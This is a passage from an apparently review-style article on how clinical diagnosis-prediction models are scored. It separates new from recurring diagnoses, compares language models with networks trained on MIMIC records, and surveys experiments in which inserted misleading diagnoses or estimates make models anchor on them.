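Their published scores suggest that they counted only new codes. Their "accuracy" divides hits by the total number of true codes, while precision@5 divides hits by at most five per visit. An average MIMIC-III visit has 12 codes, so if all of them counted, precision@5 should be about 2.4 times accuracy@5. The ratio for their best system is 1.5, which fits the average of about six new codes per visit much better.

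**Removing old diagnoses first** means deleting everything in $H$ from the ranking and letting the remaining diseases move up. This is possible in real use because the history is known at prediction time. Model A now finds both new diagnoses and beats model B, which reverses the result of full-list scoring. If model A only copied the history and ranked no other diseases, its list would be empty and it would still score 0/2.

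A language model that writes out a list of diagnoses may not provide a longer ranking to draw on. Researchers then have to ask it specifically for new diagnoses, or give it a set of candidates that leaves out the old ones. Zhang and colleagues give such a set to EviCare, the system they propose, but they don't make clear whether the language models they tested alone also got one. If they didn't, EviCare could fill its whole list with new diseases while the other models filled most of theirs with old ones, and some of the gap in their results would come from how they were scored.

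In *Foresight*, Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on timelines extracted from hospital notes to forecast a patient's next medical concept, such as a disorder, a drug or a procedure. Before scoring a forecast, they use the true answer to filter the model's output. If the true next concept is a disorder, they delete all other types of concept. If that disorder is new to the patient, they also delete everything already in the patient's timeline. If it is recurring, they also delete everything not already in the timeline.

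The stated purpose of the type filter is to stop the model from always forecasting the most common type of concept. But together the filters give the model information nobody could have in advance, namely that the next entry will be a disorder and whether the patient has had it before. In a real forecast, the model would have to predict whether the disorder will be new or a repeat. The filters supply that answer, so the score can't show whether the model repeats old diagnoses too often.

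The effect is greatest for recurring diagnoses. The invented patient has only five old diagnoses, so five guesses restricted to those must include the right one, even in random order. This probably explains much of Foresight's near-perfect scores on recurring disorders with ten guesses. For new diagnoses, the filter works much like removing the old diagnoses first.

Two other features make Foresight's figures hard to compare with those from other studies. Its "precision@10" is the share of forecasts in which at least one of ten guesses is right, so a list with one right guess and nine wrong ones scores 1, whereas its ordinary precision@10 would be 0.1. A guess also counts as right if the concept appears anywhere within a set period, such as the next 30 days, even if it isn't the next entry.

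That is why model B has two possible scores in the table. If the hospital records anemia first, model B's guess of kidney injury counts as correct for that entry, because kidney injury follows shortly, and it is correct again for the next entry. If the hospital records kidney injury first, that diagnosis is no longer new when anemia is the next entry to predict, and model B has no other correct guess. (This assumes that the model's ranking stays the same between the two entries.) The time window is still sensible, because the order in which doctors record diagnoses on a single day is weak evidence about the disease.

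Removing old diagnoses before scoring is the most direct of the three ways to test whether a model infers new disease. The full-list score is also worth reporting, because a model that can rank new diseases but never shows them is of little use to a doctor.

### The documented rule

Lyu and colleagues separate new diagnoses from old ones by selecting patients instead of filtering diagnosis lists. To score heart failure as a new diagnosis, for example, they exclude every patient who already has it recorded on the problem list or in an earlier admission. They then measure how well the model ranks the remaining patients by risk of getting the diagnosis during the current stay.

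Their copy rule from the previous section, which they call the "documented" rule, gives all the remaining patients the same probability, because none of them has the disease on file. If $s_+$ is the score of a random patient who gets the diagnosis and $s_-$ the score of one who doesn't, AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ordering:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_+ = s_-) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

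The rule did better than the trained model on all diagnoses together, so its drop to 0.5 on new ones helps confirm that the test excludes copying. A model that scores above 0.5 on new diagnoses must be using something other than an earlier record of the same disease.

A model may predict first diagnoses from very simple information. Old people get more heart failure than young people, and people who are often in the hospital get more of most diseases. Gao and colleagues trained two conventional classifiers on age, sex, race and ethnicity, and counts of past visits and codes, without any information about specific diagnoses. For first diagnoses of heart failure within two years among people aged 45 or older, the better classifier had an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.810 for their own model. Guessing would score 0.5, so the classifier achieved about three quarters of the model's improvement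 over chance. Researchers who claim that their model predicts new disease should include a baseline like this, because it is much harder to beat than 0.5.

Gao and colleagues also propose a measure that follows patients over time, the "on-time ratio". It starts from the patients who eventually develop a disease and whom the model flags for it at some point, and gives the share whom it flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis:

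$$\text{on-time ratio} = \frac{\text{patients flagged at or before the first diagnosis}}{\text{patients flagged at any time}}$$

A copy rule scores zero on this ratio, because it can flag a disease only after somebody has recorded it. The ratio excludes false alarms and patients whom the model never flags, so a model that flags everyone for everything at the first visit gets a perfect score. It therefore needs to appear alongside precision and recall.

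### Ranking patients and ranking diseases

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by their risk of one disease, while precision@k and recall@k measure how well it ranks diseases for one patient. A model can rank patients well but diseases poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose a model gives the invented patient a 20% chance of kidney injury, as in the earlier example, and gives everyone who won't get it a 2% chance. She ranks above all of them for risk of kidney injury, so the AUROC for that disease is perfect. But if the model gives each of her five old diagnoses more than a 20% chance, kidney injury isn't among her top five predictions, and her recall on it is zero.

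Conversely, a program that gives every patient the hospital's five most common diagnoses will have some hits on most lists, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every disease because it doesn't distinguish between patients.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A hospital choosing 100 patients for a kidney test needs a good ranking of patients, while a doctor who wants suggestions about one patient needs a good ranking of diseases. The measures also weight diseases differently. Lyu and colleagues average AUROC over groups of diagnoses, so an uncommon group counts as much as hypertension, whereas common diseases count most toward precision and recall.

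Language models are harder to evaluate when they write a list of diagnoses, because the list contains no probabilities for ranking patients. Gao and colleagues tested the prompted model MedGemma-27B by asking about one disease at a time and requesting a yes-or-no answer with a confidence score. They did this up to 50 times per patient and averaged the scores. Zhang and colleagues instead asked their language models for lists. The two studies tested different skills, so a good result in one wouldn't contradict a bad result in the other.

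### Old diagnoses that look new

All of these measures depend on $H$ being a complete list of what the patient has had. If an old disease is missing from $H$, it counts as new when it next appears, and sometimes even a copy rule is then scored as having predicted a new disease.

**Short look-back.** Lu and colleagues count a diagnosis as new if it is missing from the previous visit, even if an earlier visit recorded it. Suppose the coders left diabetes out of the invented patient's latest stay but had recorded it in the stay before. Diabetes, kidney injury and anemia would then all count as new at her next visit. Model A predicted diabetes by copying it from the older stay, so its recall on new diagnoses rises from 0/2 to 1/3, while Model B's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The two models are now tied, although their predictions haven't changed. Searching all earlier visits fixes this problem.

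A full diagnosis code can be new to a record that already contains its category, as in the hypertension example in the first section. Meng and colleagues avoid many such cases by grouping codes, mostly by their first three characters.

Broad categories cause the opposite error, because a new condition can count as a repeat. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, the patient's history included a cardiac complication and adhesions after surgery, which put "complications of surgical procedures or medical care" on the list of old categories. The same category was among the true diagnoses at the next visit, so predicting it would count as repeating the record. But the category is so broad that the later complication could have been a different one. Computing the repetition share with both fine and broad codes shows how much the share depends on the breadth of the codes.

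American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the period that MIMIC-IV covers. Every code changed, so a patient treated before and after the switch seems to have a set of new diseases unless researchers translate the codes.

Using category names instead of codes solves only part of the problem. Meng and colleagues give each three-character category its standard title. "Heart failure" has the same title in ICD-9 and ICD-10, but "Essential hypertension" became "Essential (primary) hypertension", so a program that compares titles letter by letter would count the renamed diagnosis as new.

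This problem may also affect the MIMIC-IV data of Zhang and colleagues, which have 842 categories. Procedure codes may explain this surprisingly high number, as suggested earlier, but the data may instead mix the old and refined versions of the CCS. Their MIMIC-III data, which use only ICD-9, have 285 categories. Subtracting these from 842 leaves 557, which is close to the number of diagnosis categories in the refined version. If the data do mix versions, many chronic diseases would have two labels and would look new at the first visit after the switch in October 2015. Counting the categories before and after the switch would show whether the versions are mixed.

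Translation between coding systems also loses data. When Gao and colleagues applied their model to records from Stanford, which use a different system, they could translate only 29% of the diagnosis entries into codes the model had learned, and they used the translated records as its input. Anyone who used such incomplete records to decide which diagnoses are new would mislabel many old ones as new.

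**Care at other hospitals.** Kraljevic and colleagues point out that their data don't contain complete histories, because people go to several institutions or move between countries. The problem list that Lyu and colleagues check helps fill these gaps, since doctors can enter conditions that another hospital diagnosed. Kraljevic and colleagues' software for extracting concepts from notes also missed about one in five mentions, which could make a disease look new when the software first detects it.

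**Late recording.** Chronic diseases often have no clear starting date. Kraljevic and colleagues note that these diseases can appear in the record a year before or after the real onset, which is one reason their study accepts forecasts within a time window. The blood tests in the diabetes study from the previous section also showed delayed recording.

When a diagnosis is recorded late or was made elsewhere, a rule that copies earlier codes can't predict it, because the code isn't in the input. But a model may find other traces of the disease. If the patient's drug list includes insulin, the model can easily predict diabetes, and the prediction counts as a new diagnosis even though her doctors have known about the disease for years. The model inferred the diabetes from other data, but it gave no early warning.

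Gao and colleagues reduce this problem by checking drug codes as well as diagnosis codes when they exclude patients who already have the disease. They suggest that researchers could also require several diagnosis codes, or a laboratory result that confirms the disease. Stricter definitions would remove more cases wrongly counted as new, but they are harder to apply at hospitals that code differently or order fewer tests.

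## Results on hospital records: new against recurring diagnoses

In every study below, models predicted new diagnoses less well than recurring ones. New diagnoses are harder for any method to predict, so that gap alone doesn't prove that the models copy the record. Comparing different models on the same patients gives stronger evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two small language models found far fewer new diagnoses than networks trained on hospital records, even though one of the two beat every network overall.

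### Two language models on the MIMIC data

Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B patients' earlier visits and asked them to predict the diagnoses at the next visit. They compared their predictions with those of seven neural networks trained on MIMIC records, three of which are in the table. RETAIN is a recurrent network from 2016 that gives each past visit its own weight. CGL learns from a graph linking patients and diseases, and BoxLM represents diseases as boxes in a many-dimensional space. The scores are precision@10, in percent.

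| Model | MIMIC-III, overall | MIMIC-III, new | MIMIC-IV, overall | MIMIC-IV, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 41.19 | 2.22 | 38.32 | 6.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.03 | 2.76 | 50.42 | 6.36 |
| RETAIN | 38.69 | 16.41 | 43.19 | 14.03 |
| CGL | 38.98 | 20.39 | 32.48 | 14.54 |
| BoxLM | 45.44 | 16.51 | 43.02 | 15.08 |

Qwen3-8B scored higher than all seven networks overall on both datasets, but lower than all seven on new diagnoses. The lowest network scores on new diagnoses were 16.41 on MIMIC-III and 10.88 on MIMIC-IV.

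Zhang and colleagues write that most of the language models' predictions were already in the patient's history, but they show the share only in a chart without numbers. For the correct predictions, we can roughly estimate the share from their other scores. With ten guesses per visit on MIMIC-III, Qwen3-8B found 32.73% of all true diagnosis categories and 2.54% of the new ones. An average visit has 12.08 categories, 6.15 of them new, so Qwen3-8B made about 4.0 correct guesses per visit, of which 0.16 were new. RETAIN found 27.68% of all categories and 15.50% of the new ones, or about 3.3 correct guesses per visit, of which 0.95 were new.

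On these figures, repeats made up about 96% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers and 71% of RETAIN's. The estimate assumes that each model gave the same list in both tests and that the dataset averages hold for the test patients. It fits the claim that the language models' correct answers are mostly repeats, but most of RETAIN's are repeats too.

LLaMA3.1-8B's scores on MIMIC-IV also look as if the model ran out of old diagnoses to list. Going from ten guesses to twenty raised the share of true categories it found only from 31.22% to 33.82%, while RETAIN's share rose from 31.49% to 45.60%. But a language model that stopped writing before it reached twenty items would produce the same pattern.

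### Whether old diagnoses filled the list

If old diagnoses took up most of the ten places, the language models had little chance to score on new ones. Zhang and colleagues removed old diagnoses from EviCare's candidates in this test but don't make clear whether they did the same for the other models. Two features of the scores help answer that question.

The language models did worse than chance at finding new diagnoses on MIMIC-III. A patient with 12 categories on record has 273 left, so ten of those picked at random would find 10/273 of the new diagnoses on average, or 3.7%. Qwen3-8B found 2.54% and LLaMA3.1-8B found 2.19%. Some categories are much more common than others, so ten real attempts at a new diagnosis should easily beat a random draw. The models must therefore have offered few new categories, or written names that matched none of them. Qwen3-8B's 2.76 reflects how rarely it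 offered a new diagnosis, and is weak evidence of how good its new guesses were.

The other clue is the position of the correct new diagnoses in the list. If a list contains only new diagnoses, with the best guesses first, the first five should include at least as many correct ones as the next five.

| Share of new diagnoses found, MIMIC-III | Guesses 1–5 | Guesses 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68% | 1.86% |
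| RETAIN | 6.95% | 8.55% |
| BoxLM | 6.47% | 8.84% |
| EviCare, using BoxLM | 14.48% | 7.57% |

Only EviCare showed the expected pattern of finding more new diagnoses in the first half of its list than in the second. The other three found more in the second half, which suggests that old diagnoses were taking up their top places. If so, comparing Qwen3-8B with RETAIN is reasonably fair because both were affected, but comparing either with EviCare is not.

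The MIMIC-IV results are less clear. Qwen3-8B found 4.36% of the new diagnoses with its first five guesses and another 3.17% with the next five, while RETAIN again found more with its second five than with its first. Perhaps old diagnoses were left out of the language models' lists in that run but not out of the networks' lists. If so, the language models did worse than the networks despite having an advantage.

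Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step barely helped. Its precision@10 on new diagnoses in MIMIC-III rose to 3.17, and to 4.16 when the researchers combined several reasoning attempts. Overall precision fell from 47.03 to about 42 with both methods. Zhang and colleagues say that these runs used the same candidate list as EviCare. That is hard to reconcile with their ablation, in which a candidate list alone raised Qwen3-8B's precision@10 on new diagnoses to 12.11. The ablation result still suggests that the model could pick out some new diagnoses when given a short list.

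### What the trained networks did better

A list with many old diagnoses can be the best list, as an earlier section showed, but BoxLM's results suggest that Qwen3-8B didn't have to miss so many new diagnoses to get its total number of correct guesses. By the same rough estimate as before, BoxLM made 3.9 correct guesses per visit on MIMIC-III, compared with 4.0 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.94 of those 3.9 were new diagnoses, about six times as many as Qwen3-8B got right.

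The networks achieved this with very little training, since the main experiments used only 5% of the training data. If that means 5% of the training patients, RETAIN and BoxLM learned from about 190 patients in MIMIC-III and 2,800 in MIMIC-IV. Such limited training makes Qwen3-8B's overall lead over them less impressive and its deficit on new diagnoses more striking.

Still, the networks, unlike the language models, were trained on some of the hospital's records. Even 190 patients are enough for a network to learn that the hospital's coders often record high blood pressure, anemia and kidney failure. It can then get new diagnoses right by listing common categories that the patient doesn't have yet, with hardly any inference about that patient.

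Kraljevic and colleagues describe this kind of error in Foresight, a transformer they trained on patient records. An older patient arrives with crushing chest pain, and the model predicts cataracts. Cataracts are common at that age, so the prediction may be correct, but it is unrelated to the chest pain.

Zhang and colleagues could have separated these explanations with a baseline that lists the hospital's most common diagnosis categories and skips those already in the patient's record. If this baseline scored near 16, RETAIN's advantage would come mostly from local frequencies, which a researcher could add to a language model's prompt in a few lines. If it scored near 5, the networks must have learned something more about which diseases follow which.

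The comparison also lacks a copy rule. If half of a patient's old categories return at the next visit, as roughly estimated earlier, copying ten categories from a single previous stay would give about five hits, more than any of these models achieved. The estimate is too uncertain to prove that copying would have scored higher, but that possibility is a reason to include a copy rule in the table.

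### Larger language models

Both language models have only 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *Risk Horizons* includes some larger ones. Its researchers gave each language model a patient's history and the 80 most frequent events in the training data, and asked it to rank the events most likely to occur at the next visit. This table gives recall@10 for diagnoses in MIMIC-IV.

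| Method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.112 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.196 |
| Meditron, 70 billion parameters, medical | 0.201 |
| Copying the last visit | 0.190 |
| RETAIN | 0.220 |
| Med-BERT, a transformer for medical codes | 0.249 |

The larger Llama found 75% more of the diagnoses than the smaller one, so Zhang and colleagues' results probably understate what bigger models can do. But both 70-billion-parameter models barely beat a rule that copies the last visit. The list of 80 events also limited them, because it would omit a patient's uncommon chronic disease and the model couldn't repeat it.

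These scores don't separate new from recurring diagnoses, so they can't show whether the larger Llama improved by inferring more new diagnoses or by choosing better among old ones. All the language models in the two studies are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence about two small models but weak evidence about language models in general.

### The gap in record-trained models

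Models trained on patient records also do much worse on new diagnoses than on recurring ones. Kraljevic and colleagues tested Foresight at two London hospital trusts and on MIMIC-III. At King's College Hospital, 80% of its first guesses for the next disorder came true within 30 days when the disorder was recurring, and 30% did when it was new. At South London and Maudsley, which treats mental illness, the figures were 78% and 34%.

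The researchers kept only new diagnoses in the model's output when the true answer was new, and only recurring ones when it was recurring, so recurring diagnoses couldn't displace new ones. This filter also made recurring diagnoses much easier to predict, as explained in the previous section.

Of the four main types of event at King's, disorders had the widest gap in accuracy between recurring and new events. For procedures, the first guess was right 92% of the time when the procedure was recurring and 68% when it was new. One plausible reason for the narrower gap is that a planned operation usually follows a predictable series of steps, whereas a new disease is not planned.

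Some of Foresight's wrong guesses named disorders that the patient did develop, but later than predicted. When Kraljevic and colleagues counted a guess as right if the disorder appeared at any later time, precision on new disorders at King's rose from 30% to 38%. Most guesses were still wrong by this looser standard, although some patients may have developed the predicted disorder after their hospital records ended.

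On MIMIC-III, Foresight's first guess was right for 46% of new disorders, better than at either London trust. This doesn't show that it forecasts better than RETAIN, which scored 16.41 on the same dataset in Zhang and colleagues' test, because the two models had different tasks. Foresight predicts the next entry in a timeline, often from the same hospital stay, while RETAIN had to predict diagnoses at a separate, later stay. Many new disorders appear within days in intensive care, and Foresight's guess counts as correct if it matches any of them.

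*Risk Horizons* reports the widest gap between new and recurring events. Its system places medical codes in a curved space suited to hierarchies, then ranks future events by their distance from the patient's latest visit. The researchers measured the two separately for the version without a language model.

| Type of event | Share that was new | Recall, recurring | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|
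| Diagnoses | 71.8% | 0.646 | 0.084 |
| Procedures | 86.6% | 0.707 | 0.171 |
| Medications | 33.9% | 0.854 | 0.339 |

Most of the diagnoses were new, but recurring diagnoses accounted for about 75% of the correct predictions, calculated by multiplying each group's share of diagnoses by its recall. This is close to the 71% estimated for RETAIN. The system's recall@10 for diagnoses was 0.195, barely above the 0.190 from copying the last visit. Four of the six trained sequence models in the same comparison scored below the copy rule.

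The 71.8% share is much higher than the roughly half in Zhang and colleagues' data, mainly because *Risk Horizons* predicts full diagnosis codes instead of broad categories. About 63% of its diagnosis codes come from ICD-10 and 37% from ICD-9. If the researchers didn't translate between the two, some misses on new diagnoses might only be failures to predict a different code for a disease already in the patient's record.

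Lu and colleagues found signs that record-trained models rank new diagnoses fairly close behind old ones. Their model, Chet, learns which diseases tend to occur together and how a patient's diseases change between visits. On MIMIC-III, it found 28.64% of the true diagnosis codes with ten predictions, versus 26.64% for CGL, the next best model. They report that most of Chet's improvement came from diagnoses absent at the previous visit.

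When they also lengthened the list from 10 guesses to 40, hits on these emerging diagnoses came close to matching hits on persistent ones. We would expect this if the models put old diagnoses at the top and reasonable new candidates just below. Lu and colleagues look back only one visit to decide what is new, but their patients average 2.66 visits, so for most of them the previous visit is the whole history.

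### The gap is smaller when models rank patients

The results look quite different when a model ranks patients by their risk of one disease. The transformer that Lyu and colleagues trained on intensive care records had an average AUROC of 0.717 for all discharge diagnoses and 0.693 for new ones, a drop of only 0.024.

The transformer's area under the precision-recall curve fell by half, from 0.174 for all diagnoses to 0.086 for new ones, mostly because new diagnoses are rarer. A model that gives every patient the same score gets an area equal to the share of patients with the disease, which averaged 0.019 for new diagnoses and about 0.033 for all diagnoses. The transformer's area was therefore about 4.5 times this baseline for new diagnoses and about 5 times for all diagnoses.

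These results are the best evidence here that a model trained on patient records can predict disease that isn't yet in the record. The model predicts diagnoses for the current stay a day after the patient enters intensive care, so it can use that day's blood tests, drugs and vital signs. A model predicting the next visit from old codes has much less information about the patient's new illness.

The transformer did little better than guessing on new cases of rare diseases, with an AUROC of 0.514 across 233 rare groups of diagnoses. This was partly because Lyu and colleagues had merged uncommon codes, so the model could not represent 264 of the 333 rare groups, and each of these automatically scored 0.5. If the same proportion applies to the 233 groups, the rest averaged about 0.57, which is still poor. For all cases of rare diseases, including recurring ones, the rule based on prior documentation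 scored 0.776 and the transformer 0.515.

Kleiman, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *High-Throughput Machine Learning from Electronic Health Records*, made a similar comparison for thousands of diseases. They trained a separate random forest (a method that combines the votes of many decision trees) for each ICD-9 diagnosis code, using the records of 1.1 million patients at one health system. They then picked 100,000 other patients who had visited in 2013 and predicted which codes these patients would receive in 2014.

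When the test included people who had already had the diagnosis, the average AUROC was 0.774 over 2,538 codes. With first diagnoses only, it was 0.697 over 2,130 codes. Fewer codes qualified because each needed at least 30 patients who received it. Kleiman and colleagues think the true performance lies between the two averages. Counting every repeat overstates performance for chronic diseases, but leaving out all repeats understates it for diseases like influenza, where a second code usually means a second infection.

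### Why a gap can appear without copying

The forests in Kleiman and colleagues' study couldn't have learned to copy the code they were predicting, because it was missing from every training record. The researchers cut off each patient's record before the code first appeared, and they chose comparison patients who had never had it. Yet the average AUROC was 0.077 higher when the test included repeat diagnoses.

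The likely explanation is that people who have had a disease before also have its usual drugs, tests and complications on record, and the forests could use all of these. For example, someone who has had a heart attack probably takes several heart medicines. A closely related code might also have stood in for the missing one. Either way, a model can do better on recurring diagnoses without repeating the earlier diagnosis.

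First diagnoses are also harder to predict further ahead. In a separate experiment with patients matched by age and sex, Kleiman and colleagues predicted them with an average AUROC of 0.803 one month ahead, 0.758 six months ahead and 0.524 twenty years ahead. They point out that a forecast one month ahead may partly be a diagnosis of a disease the patient already has. A next-visit test mixes such cases with others in which the patient returns years later, when the old record contains few signs of the new illness.

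Many new diagnoses also have causes that no medical record could reveal. *Risk Horizons* gives the example of a patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of cancer. The system predicted acute kidney failure, hypertensive kidney disease, obesity and atrial fibrillation, but the patient fell at home and came to the hospital with a broken facial bone and shock from loss of fluid. The prediction of hypertensive kidney disease was close to one of the true answers, chronic kidney disease, but the test gave credit only for exact codes, so the system scored zero on diagnoses.

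It is unclear how many new diagnoses are unforeseeable in this way. *Risk Horizons* found that only 2.2% of new diagnoses had never appeared in the earlier history of any patient it analyzed. The system almost never predicted these, but they are far too few to explain a recall of 0.084. Falls and infections are common in hospital records, but a model has no way to tell which patient will have one next.

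A forecast can also make medical sense and still be wrong. Kraljevic and colleagues asked five clinicians to write 34 imaginary patient histories and judge Foresight's forecasts for them. They considered the top forecast relevant in 33. On real patients at King's, the top forecast of a new disorder came true within a month only 30% of the time. The two tests used different patients and standards, but some gap is expected because a sick person usually has many plausible next diagnoses and gets only a few of them.

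These difficulties affect every model that predicts for the same patients. They can explain why RETAIN found only 15.50% of the new diagnoses in MIMIC-III, but not why Qwen3-8B found a sixth as many.

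## Experiments that insert a misleading diagnosis or treatment

A score on hospital records can show that a model repeats old diagnoses, but an experiment is needed to show what it would have predicted without them. Researchers keep the facts about a patient the same, add a wrong diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment, and compare the model's answers with and without the addition. If nothing else in the input has changed, the addition caused any difference in the answers.

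Most models in these experiments shifted toward the inserted suggestion, often by a large amount. This can be reasonable, because a diagnosis in a patient's record is evidence that the patient has the disease. It is a mistake, called anchoring, when the model stays with a suggested diagnosis even though the evidence points elsewhere. To distinguish anchoring from a reasonable shift, we need to know how much the suggestion should have counted, and few of the experiments were designed to determine this.

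### A made-up estimate in real records

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, one of the two small models in the *EviCare* comparison, on 2,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, half of whom later needed a breathing machine. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, the model estimated how likely the patient was to need the machine within the next day. From the second point on, the prompt also included a "previous assessment", which in the key experiment was a made-up probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

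Raising the number from 10% to 90% raised the model's own estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a second group of patients, for whom the model estimated the need for drugs to raise blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

The researchers also kept the previous assessment fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. In the strongest improvement, the patient took 14 fewer breaths a minute, had an oxygen saturation 7 points higher and needed 4 liters less oxygen a minute. This lowered the model's estimate by 25.6 points, so an unsupported number had about as much influence as a large improvement in breathing. An equally strong deterioration raised the estimate by 45.2 points, which shows that the model did take the patient's condition into account. Restating the old measurements changed the estimate by only 0.7 points, which suggests that extra text alone has little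 effect.

The model should have given the number very little weight. Each prompt summarized the previous 24 hours of measurements, and the last prompt came 24 hours after admission, so the model already had nearly everything an earlier assessment could have used. Giving weight to that assessment would count the same measurements twice. A real earlier assessment might add a little about trends that the summaries leave out, but a number without reasons adds almost nothing. Most of the 26 points therefore looks like anchoring.

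Zeng and Zhang also gave models their own real earlier assessments, and this evidence of harm is weaker. Qwen3-8B's error grew in 46.2% of cases and shrank in 30.3%, and its average error rose by 3.6 points. The average error also rose in the seven other models they tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. But Qwen3-8B's estimates had also risen by 9.5 points on average, and a general rise is enough to increase the error when most patients don't need the machine. If a share $\pi$ of the cases end in ventilation and the rise is unrelated to which ones, then

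$$\text{change in average error} = 9.5 \times (1 - 2\pi) .$$

With $\pi = 0.31$, this gives 3.6 points, which accounts for the whole increase. A share of about 31% is plausible, since half the patients never needed the machine and some of the others needed it more than a day later. The model may simply have predicted worse outcomes whenever its input included an earlier assessment. Its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.545 without the assessments and 0.541 with them.

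### First diagnoses that stay wrong

A model can also anchor on its own earlier diagnosis. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. The models had to request test results one at a time and give a diagnosis after each of three rounds. The researchers did not insert a wrong diagnosis, so they observed anchoring but did not test it in a controlled way.

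In 323 cases, a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these (65.6%) its third diagnosis was also wrong or only partly right. Braitsch and colleagues describe this as pronounced anchoring. But only 49.2% of the 307 correct first diagnoses were still correct at the end, and a model that merely stuck to its first answer would have kept more of them.

The likely reason is that the third round required a more specific diagnosis. Models often named the right disease but not the subtype that the new genetic results pointed to. In one case, they correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute leukemia but lost credit for leaving out details of the classification. An answer can therefore count as "still wrong" even though the model revised it sensibly.

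Another reason is that the models requested less information in the third round. They obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the third. A model that never requests the genetic test can't use the result to correct its diagnosis, whether or not it is anchored on its first one.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In 1,008 evaluations of reasoning from 17 models, Braitsch and colleagues found errors in 89. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias, but it appeared in only a small fraction of the reasoning. Models differed greatly in how often they corrected faulty first diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

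### Comparisons with clinicians

Doctors anchor too, so giving them the same cases as the models allows a comparison. A 2026 study by Sheppert and colleagues, which Zeng and Zhang cite, reports that language models showed more diagnostic anchoring than physicians when both had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, also used multiple-choice cases to compare 47 clinicians, including some medical students, with 22 models available in June 2026.

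One case is a 22-year-old man with five days of fever, cough and muscle pain. The correct answer is an upper respiratory infection. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which makes malaria a tempting answer. Both versions list the same four options, and the answer key marks malaria wrong in both.

| Group, 21 shared cases | Tempting answer, no added detail | Tempting answer, detail added | Correct, no added detail | Correct, detail added |
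|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Every model chose the tempting answer more often than the clinicians did. The lowest rates were 53.6% for GPT-5.5 and 57.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Gemma 4 26B chose it every time.

The difference from clinicians is striking, but whether all of it counts as error depends on the answer key. Recent travel to Nigeria is a relevant fact about the patient. Malaria is common there, and doctors would normally test for it urgently in anyone with a fever after such a trip. Physicians on the research team checked that the added detail never made the tempting answer the most likely one, but other doctors could reasonably disagree in a case like this.

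The added detail also had an unusually large effect on the 21 cases that clinicians saw. Across all 100 cases, it led the three strongest models to choose the tempting answer 50.7% of the time, up from 22.6%, which is about half the increase in the table. These models also got about a third of the 100 questions wrong without the added detail, so either many of the cases are hard or the answer key is doubtful in some of them.

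The results depended heavily on the instructions. When Nadkarni and Omar told the three strongest models to prioritize common causes and not let vivid details decide the answer, the models chose the tempting answer in 25.6% of the cases with the detail. When the instructions stressed not missing rare or serious diseases, the models chose it in 73.5%. The models could evidently discount the detail, so part of the original effect may come from how they interpreted the task. The most likely disease in a feverish traveler can differ from the one to rule out first.

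An older comparison found a smaller difference between doctors and a model. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT the cases from five earlier experiments with 265 medical residents in the Netherlands. In one experiment, the researchers had added distracting details to the patient's history. For a man with stomach cancer, for instance, they added smoking, long-term use of anti-inflammatory painkillers and a father who had had a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer.

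| Share of diagnoses correct | Residents | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting details | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Details at the end | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Details at the beginning | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

GPT-4 lost more than half its accuracy when the details came first, while the residents lost a little over a quarter. The difference between GPT-4 and the residents wasn't statistically significant, and the five experiments included only 42 cases in total.

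Painkiller use and family history are real reasons to suspect an ulcer, so some of the drop may come from sound reasoning about misleading facts. The gap between 0.34 and 0.25 is harder to justify, because the same details shouldn't count for more at the start of a history than at the end.

Two of the five experiments put the misleading information outside the patient's history. Residents first assessed a different patient with a similar-looking disease, or read a Wikipedia page about such a disease, and their accuracy then fell by about 15 points. GPT-4's accuracy didn't change, even when the researchers told it to keep the earlier cases in mind. If this holds for other models, old diagnoses could mislead models that predict new diagnoses, because they are part of the history, where misleading information did affect GPT-4.

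### Wrong answers suggested in exam questions

The largest of the older experiments, reported in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024), used 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The researchers added one sentence to each question to make a test set called BiasMedQA. They wrote seven versions of the sentence, each modeled on a bias known in doctors. In the table, X stands for one of the wrong answers.

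| Added sentence | Bias |
|---|---|
| "You believe most of your colleagues think that X is the correct answer." | False consensus |
| "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as X based on past cases." | Frequency |
| "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms that you diagnosed with X." | Recency |
| "You were previously confident that the correct answer is X." | Confirmation |
| "The patient is convinced that various medical sources suggest the correct answer is X." | Self-diagnosis |
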